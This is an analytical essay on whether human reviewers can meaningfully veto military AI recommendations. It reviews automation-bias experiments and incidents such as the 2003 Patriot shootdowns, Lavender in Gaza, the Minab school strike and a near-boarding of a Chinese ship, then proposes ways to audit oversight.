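*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants that its advice was random or whether their answers were right.

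In the first experiment, with 135 students, people reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right. In the second, with 423 Americans online, the reversal rate was 67.3 per cent and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. A plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box changed people's minds nearly as often as a talking humanoid robot.

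The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They could not look at the photographs again, they rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and those in the second experiment thought the robot was better at the task than they were. That belief was mistaken, but they had no way to check it. This is therefore a fair test of how well people use a veto without independent evidence, and they used it badly. More encouragingly, they were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way round, so they resisted advice to kill more than advice to hold back.

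*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

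In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Among those with AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates show how readily each group followed AI advice, not how often it was misled. The average participant had also scored only 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and so had little to lose by taking advice.

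### Cadets, soldiers and analysts

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In the paper's statistical model, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

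The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to have included nearly every trial with AI advice. With 236 cadets completing five easy rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and the paper counts 516. The same calculation for civilians gives 1,560, and the paper counts 1,592. If it did include them, a cadet who was right, received matching advice from the AI and kept her answer would count as having rejected the advice, which would make the aversion figures far too high. The 8.3 per cent would be a little too low, because some of the wrong advice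 would have matched an answer that was already wrong.

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is probably real, but it is less clear that training caused it. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and knowledge of AI, though they do not claim to have proved the cause. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good calibration. It would be good calibration in a headquarters where the label was accurate, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

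Serving soldiers, by contrast, seem to trust machine recommendations too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, describes two experiments that used a close replica of a real targeting system and involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently by the same researchers, adds that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The researchers found no automation bias in this setting, and they warn that this is a single study with clear limitations.

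This is the best evidence so far that military reviewers don't automatically approve machine recommendations. But it shows only that soldiers trusted software less than they trusted an officer, not that they caught the software's mistakes. If they approved nearly everything the officers sent and slightly less of what the software sent, they would look averse to algorithms while still approving most of the software's errors.

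Two smaller studies also found that people doubted machines. *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, had a robot or a human advise people on moral dilemmas. Many of those advised by the robot questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none reported following it blindly. People are poor at reporting their own reasons, though, as the experiment with the switched photographs showed. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students in computer science reviewed recommendations taken from reports by the Dutch national cyber security centre. They tended to disagree with a recommendation when they thought an AI had made it. These students resemble intelligence analysts more than any other group here does, but not closely.

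Self-confidence may explain part of the difference between these results and the drone experiment. Holbrook's participants who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, and those who changed them at about 49. In the nine-country study, people with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who had got nothing right in practice did so more than 25 per cent of the time. If this pattern holds in a headquarters, officers will defer most on the questions they find hardest, where the machine's errors are also least likely to be obvious.

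### Experienced professionals

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7 per cent when it was correct. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5 and 82.3 per cent.

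Experience helped a great deal, but the experts were still wrong more than half the time on images they were trained to read. They could see the whole mammogram, so they did not lack evidence. The suggestion probably changed how they looked at it. Fingerprint examiners show a similar effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible matches before giving it to examiners, whose attention followed the shuffled order as if it were the computer's ranking.

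*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

### When two are better than one

An army deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs to compare how the machine performs with the reviewer and without. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as proponents of human final authority recommend.

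The results are given as g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly biased against the pairs, because choosing the better partner after seeing the results favours partners whose scores were raised by luck.

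The pair outperformed both the people and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

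The kind of task mattered too. Pairing people with AI reduced performance when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). Approving or rejecting a strike recommendation is a task of this kind. Pairing seemed to improve performance when the task was to create something, such as a text or a picture (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance.

Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint from October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone cover 420 papers on generative AI and report similar results. Human–AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), though only 54 experiments allowed that second comparison. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only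 30 papers at each stage, so the agreement with the 2024 result is more convincing than any single figure.

The experiments show that a reviewer often makes a good machine less accurate. This weakens premise 4, but less than the averages suggest, because accuracy counts every error equally. In every 1,000 detections, the reviewer from the earlier example stops 50 of the vision model's 100 errors but also blocks 90 of the 900 correct detections of launchers, so the share of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86 per cent. By Vaccaro's measure, the pair performs worse than the machine alone. An army that considers 50 mistaken strikes worse than 90 escaped launchers should still keep the reviewer.

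### Whether explanations help the reviewer

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explaining how an AI reached its advice helps people avoid accepting wrong advice. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school entrance test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People advised by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve results further. People accepted more of the AI's recommendations when explanations were included, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

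Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the two working together. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their score, even if they don't understand its reasoning. The same effect could account for why explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis. Their 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations.

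The Israeli experiments fit this pattern. Explainable features reduced soldiers' aversion to the software, and more detailed information closed the gap between strikes based on software and strikes based on human intelligence. An army might welcome that if the software is usually right. But if an explanation makes soldiers more willing to approve strikes in general, they will also approve more mistaken ones.

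Recent studies of other kinds of explanation are also discouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with online workers on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label without explanation, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and online workers 75.5 per cent. Wrong suggestions also misled people when the AI added written reasons or highlighted parts of the text. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes or reoffending with an AI's help, and some also received an analysis of the AI's prediction written by a language model. In the first experiment, the analysis made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. These studies give little support to the claim in DARPA's retrospective that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong.

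Explanations have helped when they made the AI's answer easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which a total of 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's advice. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation drew the AI's route, because they could quickly see whether the route ran through a wall. The explanation made little difference in easy mazes because people could already check the answer easily.

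An assessment that cites message 12 of the intercepts shortens the officer's check because she can open the message and read it, just as anyone can compare a drawn route with the walls. A heat map over a launcher doesn't shorten the check, since she would still have to know whether the vehicle was real. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, likewise found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. It also found that simplistic or demanding explanations could make misplaced trust more likely.

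### Judging before seeing the advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, divides the ways to reduce over-reliance on AI into those that help people understand the AI and those that make them weigh the evidence themselves. The simplest way to make reviewers weigh the evidence is to hide the machine's answer until they have recorded their own. Psychologists call this and similar measures cognitive forcing.

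In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of presenting a machine's advice to people planning healthy meals. Some people had to decide first and could then revise, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Staff who dislike such a procedure will probably find ways around it, for example by recording a token first answer.

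Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation can also make people too stubborn. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In the earlier inequality, the design raised both r, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and s, the share of right ones they reject. An army would gain only if the benefit of rejecting more wrong recommendations outweighed the harm of rejecting more right ones.

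Recording people's first answers also doesn't guarantee that they will stick to them. Holbrook's participants always answered before the robot spoke, and most of them still changed their minds when it disagreed. No group heard the robot first, so participants might have deferred even more if they had. In her article for the Lieber Institute, Greipl thinks that time limits and other rules that force decision-makers to engage with the output may reduce the risk but are unlikely to be enough.

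Even a reviewer's unaided judgment may not be independent of the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people worked with an AI that made systematic errors. People who had used the AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has seen a thousand detections may therefore have learned from the model to treat gravel as a sign of a launcher, and her unaided judgment will then agree with the model because she has learned its error. A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that such warnings reduced this effect.

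The main drawback of having people judge before they see the machine's recommendation is the extra labour. A commander can write down his own view of one strike first. But the army bought the vision model because analysts cannot watch all the footage, and an analyst who had to judge every frame before seeing the model's boxes would save no time. Judging first therefore suits the few decisions near the end of the chain.

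### Green's objection and the difference a commander makes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green drew on results like these to assess 41 policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require and, worse, that the policies can legitimise flawed software. Officials answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who approves its output, so a system that should never have entered service is adopted. When it fails, that person takes the blame, and the agency and the vendor largely escape it.

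Something like this may already have happened in the military. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that systems advising commanders have received little policy scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" about the human role. Greipl objects that the law of armed conflict similarly assumes a perfectly rational decision-maker in control of his tools. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, applies the criticism to the comfort people take from the story of Petrov.

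Supporters of human authority can reply that laboratory volunteers are poor substitutes for a commander. A student trying to remember a photograph has no training in the task, no staff to consult and no lives depending on his decision. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military threat detection. The reply is fair, but each of these differences could make a commander either better or worse than the volunteers at reviewing machine recommendations.

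The cadets' results suggest that training probably helps, but the radiologists had far more training and still followed wrong suggestions about half the time. Training may also teach people to rely too much on a system. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and an officer who followed those procedures would over-rely on it even without any bias of her own.

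A commander's staff can supply independent evidence, which no volunteer had, but it can also keep evidence from the commander. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention uncertainty about where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. A commander who receives such a briefing has less to go on than a volunteer who at least saw the picture.

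The reluctance to kill in Holbrook's simulation suggests that high stakes make people more careful. But war also exhausts people, and in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. An officer may also be more afraid of being blamed for ignoring a warning that turns out to be true than for trusting a system that everyone else trusted.

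Perhaps the most important difference between the experiments and real service is how often the machine is wrong. Experimenters need many errors to get a result, so their machine advisers were wrong in up to half the trials. A system that an army agreed to use would be wrong much less often, and people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search pictures for targets, as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. On this point, reviewers would probably do worse in service than they did in the experiments.

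Most of these studies also leave out cases where the machine fails to report something it should. In the cadets' experiment, people who got no advice in a round could not revise their answer, so the researchers could not measure how often someone fails to act because the machine gave no advice. A commander's training and staff might help him notice a threat that the software did not report, but final authority over recommendations does not prompt him to look for one.

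Green proposes that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that its planned human oversight will work. His objection therefore does not depend on commanders behaving like students. Replying that commanders are different does not meet his requirement, because it casts doubt on the existing experiments without providing results for commanders. The Israeli study comes closest to providing them, but an army would still need to know how many of the software's wrong recommendations its officers stopped.

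## Military cases in which people acted on mistaken machine output

Armies seldom publish how many machine recommendations their officers reject, but a few well-reported mistakes show what information people had and how long they had to examine it. These cases became public because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so, like Petrov's story, they are a poor guide to how often people catch a machine's errors.

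### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In 2003 it ran conventional software, which classified approaching objects using rules written by engineers. On 23 March, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on board.

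According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the object an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

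Better evidence existed outside the battery, but the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The inquiry also criticised the classification rule for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and thought it should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew would have learned from an explanation of the output that the object was flying like such a missile, which the symbol already implied. They would have gained more from knowing beforehand how many harmless objects fitted the rule, but their training had not focused on false alarms.

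On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers told the battery to make its launchers ready, but nobody told it to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, while the officers thought they could still decide whether to fire.

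The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found that the identification equipment was poor, that there was no adequate shared picture of the airspace, and that Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews learning to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. More control might well have saved White, but the crew that shot down the Tornado already had control and decided to fire.

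The board's figures show why that crew should have been more doubtful. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during about a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If one aircraft in a hundred had a faulty transponder, about 410 friendly flights would have failed to answer a challenge, so a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. Two of the system's eleven targets were friendly aircraft, a far higher error rate than two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties suggests.

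Opacity explains little of what happened in these two cases. The crews may not have known the classification rules in detail, but engineers knew them, and the rules were too broad. Haste and missing communications caused most of the harm in the first case, and an automatic setting caused most of it in the second.

### Lavender in Gaza

Nearly everything the public knows about Lavender comes from one investigation and the Israeli military's denial of it. The journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine in April 2024, after interviewing six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. According to these officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members and identified people with similar traits, such as sharing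 a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones often. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

The officers said that the army adopted these lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. After that, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

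If the sample was representative, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The true figure could be higher, since one source said the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. The officers also said the army changed the rating it required, and lowering it would normally add more people with no real connection to either group.

Checking for a man's voice or name would catch very few of these errors. It would save a woman the software had wrongly marked, but not a man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. Abraham's sources mention both shared names and reused phones. If a tenth of the wrongly marked people were women, the check would stop a tenth of the errors.

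The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement published by the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack, and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

The denial that software predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In it, a senior officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit described a tool that starts from known members of a group and finds others like them. The claim about analysts is harder to judge. A directive may well require an independent examination that officers under pressure did not carry out, so both sides' accounts could be true. Nobody has publicly traced a particular death to one of Lavender's mistakes. The 10 per cent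 error rate and the 20-second review therefore remain allegations, though they come from people in a position to know.

If the allegations are true, policy explains most of what went wrong. These officers could have checked the intelligence behind a name if their superiors had wanted them to, since they were not facing an incoming missile. An explanation of the rating might have helped them a little. If the screen had shown that a man's score depended mainly on his phone, an officer could have asked who was carrying that phone now, but finding out would have taken much longer than 20 seconds.

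### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence against it is strong. Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks, and The New York Times (2026) reported within two weeks that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

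On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The Pentagon's investigation has been nearly complete for months. In October, officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about events inside the US military therefore comes from unnamed officials.

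The error began in the official US target database, which still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had been part of a Guard naval compound. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times in the following years but did not correct the entry.

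The next step involved the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of the Pentagon's Maven programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, describes how Maven suggested targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A later Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), adds that the Minab site was entered into Maven under its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The mistaken output was thus the site's high place on a target list, though it is unclear whether a machine-learning model played any part in the ranking.

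People disagree about how much Maven was to blame. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, since the site had probably been on a target list for years. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because even an internet search could have turned up the school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's role as unclear, but also mentions an "AI-generated target list" that people did not supervise adequately.

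Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, had relied too much on Maven. The staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

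These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The allegation is that people took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked, which is a form of automation bias. None of them includes a claim that Maven invented the naval facility. Palantir could be right about its duties, and Centcom's staff could still have misunderstood them.

CNN's sources, by contrast, say the warnings did exist. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's report, carried by KEYT, says senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. If this and Bloomberg's account are both right, some staff were waiting for a warning that their superiors had already dismissed. The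 UN mission describes another failure, in which the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately.

Recent satellite images would have given a reviewer good reason to object, because they show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch by 2018. But the Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. Albergotti points out that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

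There was also very little time at the end. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. But cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced Centcom's civilian-harm team, the people most likely to ask about a school, from ten to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. Investigators don't know whether a review would have caught the error.

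Haste explains why nobody looked again in February, but by then the false entry had gone uncorrected through years of peace. Most of the error therefore came from bad data, and the decision to go ahead without fresh checks made it deadly. Model opacity had little to do with it. A faithful explanation of Maven's recommendation would have cited the site's label as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that label was the mistake. The date of the latest image would have been far more useful than such an explanation.

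Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. If so, an automated check can do part of what people expect from a human veto, and can do so for a thousand targets a day. But commanders who bypassed alerts in February could also bypass these flags.

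### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported, citing four unnamed sources, that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the story briefly, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarizes it more fully.

By this account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and generated a finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst believed the finding and used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report. Commanders therefore received a document that looked like any other intelligence report, much as in the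 earlier example of a language model's summary pasted under the usual heading.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

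No official has publicly confirmed any of this. The Pentagon and the special operations command did not respond to CNN, and Centcom did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its conclusion. That may be right, but without knowing the cargo it is hard to rule out that the chatbot misread an ambiguous entry for industrial equipment. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

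CNN's reporting doesn't explain why the officials looked again, and this is its most important gap. The military has a safeguard that worked if someone always rechecks the sources before US forces board a foreign ship, but it was lucky if an officer just happened to be curious that day. The rest of the reporting makes luck more plausible, since CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

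Opacity played a larger part here than at Minab. The analyst could not see how the chatbot had got from the intelligence to its conclusion about nuclear parts, and so could not spot the faulty step. But the analyst could have checked the conclusion against the cargo manifest, and the commanders could have asked for the manifest if they had known that a chatbot had interpreted it. An explanation from the chatbot would probably have been another confidently worded paragraph, useful only if it had led someone to return to the documents. The standard format did more damage than the opacity because it left out the chatbot's role, the one fact that would have made an experienced officer suspicious.

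### Where the veto worked

Among these cases, only the ship case clearly supports a human veto, assuming that CNN's sources are right. The boarding required people and took time to prepare, and officials used some of that time to check the evidence. But people had also moved the error through most of the process. The chatbot could not send a report to anyone, and an analyst with the authority to reject its conclusion passed it on.

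The Tornado is a harder case because the crew that fired had final authority and made a check independent of the classification, by challenging the aircraft electronically. The check failed because the Tornado's equipment was broken and the crew gave too much weight to the lack of a reply. They might have done better with another minute or a working link to headquarters. White's death is not evidence against human approval, because by Scharre's account nobody approved the shot.

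Minab had more human approval than any of the other cases and probably benefited least from it. If the analysts, lawyers and commanders who normally review a target all relied on the same database entry, their approvals provided little more assurance than one person's. As Abraham's sources describe it, Lavender's review is the clearest example of approval that checked almost nothing, because confirming that a target is male is no evidence that he is a militant. In both cases, a commander could truthfully have said that a human made the final decision.

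These cases may make opacity seem less important than it is, because reporters and inquiries can recognise a machine's error only when there is evidence of it outside the software. Such evidence existed in every case here, and anyone can see that a Tornado was not a missile or that a building was a school. But if software wrongly marks a man as a militant and a bomb destroys his house, his phone and everyone who could vouch for him, the strike may stay in the records as a success.

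## What a person needs in order to hold real authority over an opaque system

The officers who reviewed Lavender's lists said they could reject any name but did not have to look at the intelligence behind it. A veto is likely to stop errors only if the person who holds it has evidence that the system did not supply, time to use that evidence, knowledge of where the system fails, a record of where the information came from, and freedom to refuse without penalty. The nuclear powers' pledges of human control specify none of these. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Such safeguards are more useful if an outsider with the right clearances, such as an inspector general, can check that they are in place.

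### Checking the five conditions

An inspector can check whether reviewers had independent evidence by drawing fifty past decisions from the files and tracing whatever the reviewer consulted back to its original source. If the only item in a file besides the software's output is a radar track that the software had already used, the reviewer had no independent evidence for that decision.

Time is easier to measure, because most software logs when a recommendation appeared and when somebody approved it. Suppose an unhurried analyst needs eight minutes to compare a detection with recent satellite images. If the median approval takes forty seconds, most reviewers are not making the comparison, even if the procedure requires it. The inspector should use logs from the busiest days, when reviewers have the least time, because an average over quiet weeks would hide those hours.

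The inspector can test whether a reviewer knows where the model fails by giving her forty frames the model has already scored, hiding the scores, and asking her which frames it got wrong. Someone who knows the model well should do clearly better than a colleague who knows only its average error rate. Neither the inspector nor the reviewer needs to understand how the network works.

Financial auditors pick an entry in the accounts and ask for the invoice. An inspector can check the provenance of an intelligence report the same way, by picking a sentence and asking for the original intercept or image, its date, and the name and version of any model that processed it. If CNN's sources are right, the report on the Chinese cargo ship would probably have failed this test, because it did not mention the chatbot.

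Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to check, since few officers will complain on the record about a superior. But the inspector can compare how much effort approval and refusal take. If approval takes one click while refusal takes a written justification and a call to a colonel, the procedure discourages refusal. The inspector can also check refusal rates. If tests show that the model is wrong one time in ten, a section that has approved a thousand recommendations in a row is not using its veto. Promotion records may show what happened to officers whose refusals turned out to be mistaken. An officer should still answer for a careless refusal, provided her superiors are as hard on careless approvals.

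An army can also test the whole arrangement at once by mixing known errors into the recommendations during an exercise, then counting how many the reviewers stop and how many correct recommendations they reject. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. The army's test would give roughly the proof that Green wants from agencies before they adopt an algorithm, but it takes many trials. By the 3/n rule, a team that stops all of 30 planted errors has shown only that it probably misses fewer than one in ten. Staff who know they are in an exercise may also be more alert than they would be weeks into a war.

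### Prediction instead of explanation

Opacity makes the third condition, knowing where the system fails, the hardest to meet. Wood argues that soldiers can learn this without being able to explain the system. They need to predict its behaviour, and military training already teaches people when a weapon will and will not work without teaching them to design or repair it. He therefore thinks explanations help engineers more than soldiers.

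He uses "prediction" in a fairly modest sense. In an example he takes from Holland Michel, a drone maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can say exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, and the same would be true of a human scout. But the operator does need to know how the drone will behave if it meets, say, a flooded passage.

Wood then considers when a soldier could use an explanation. If a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read one, and a list written beforehand of everything the weapon might encounter would be too long to use. If a person supervises the system, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused its error, and a full one may require more time and technical training than a combatant has. Wood also worries that commanders may assume anyone trained on a similar system can operate one that explains itself, and that explainability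 may become a formality before deployment.

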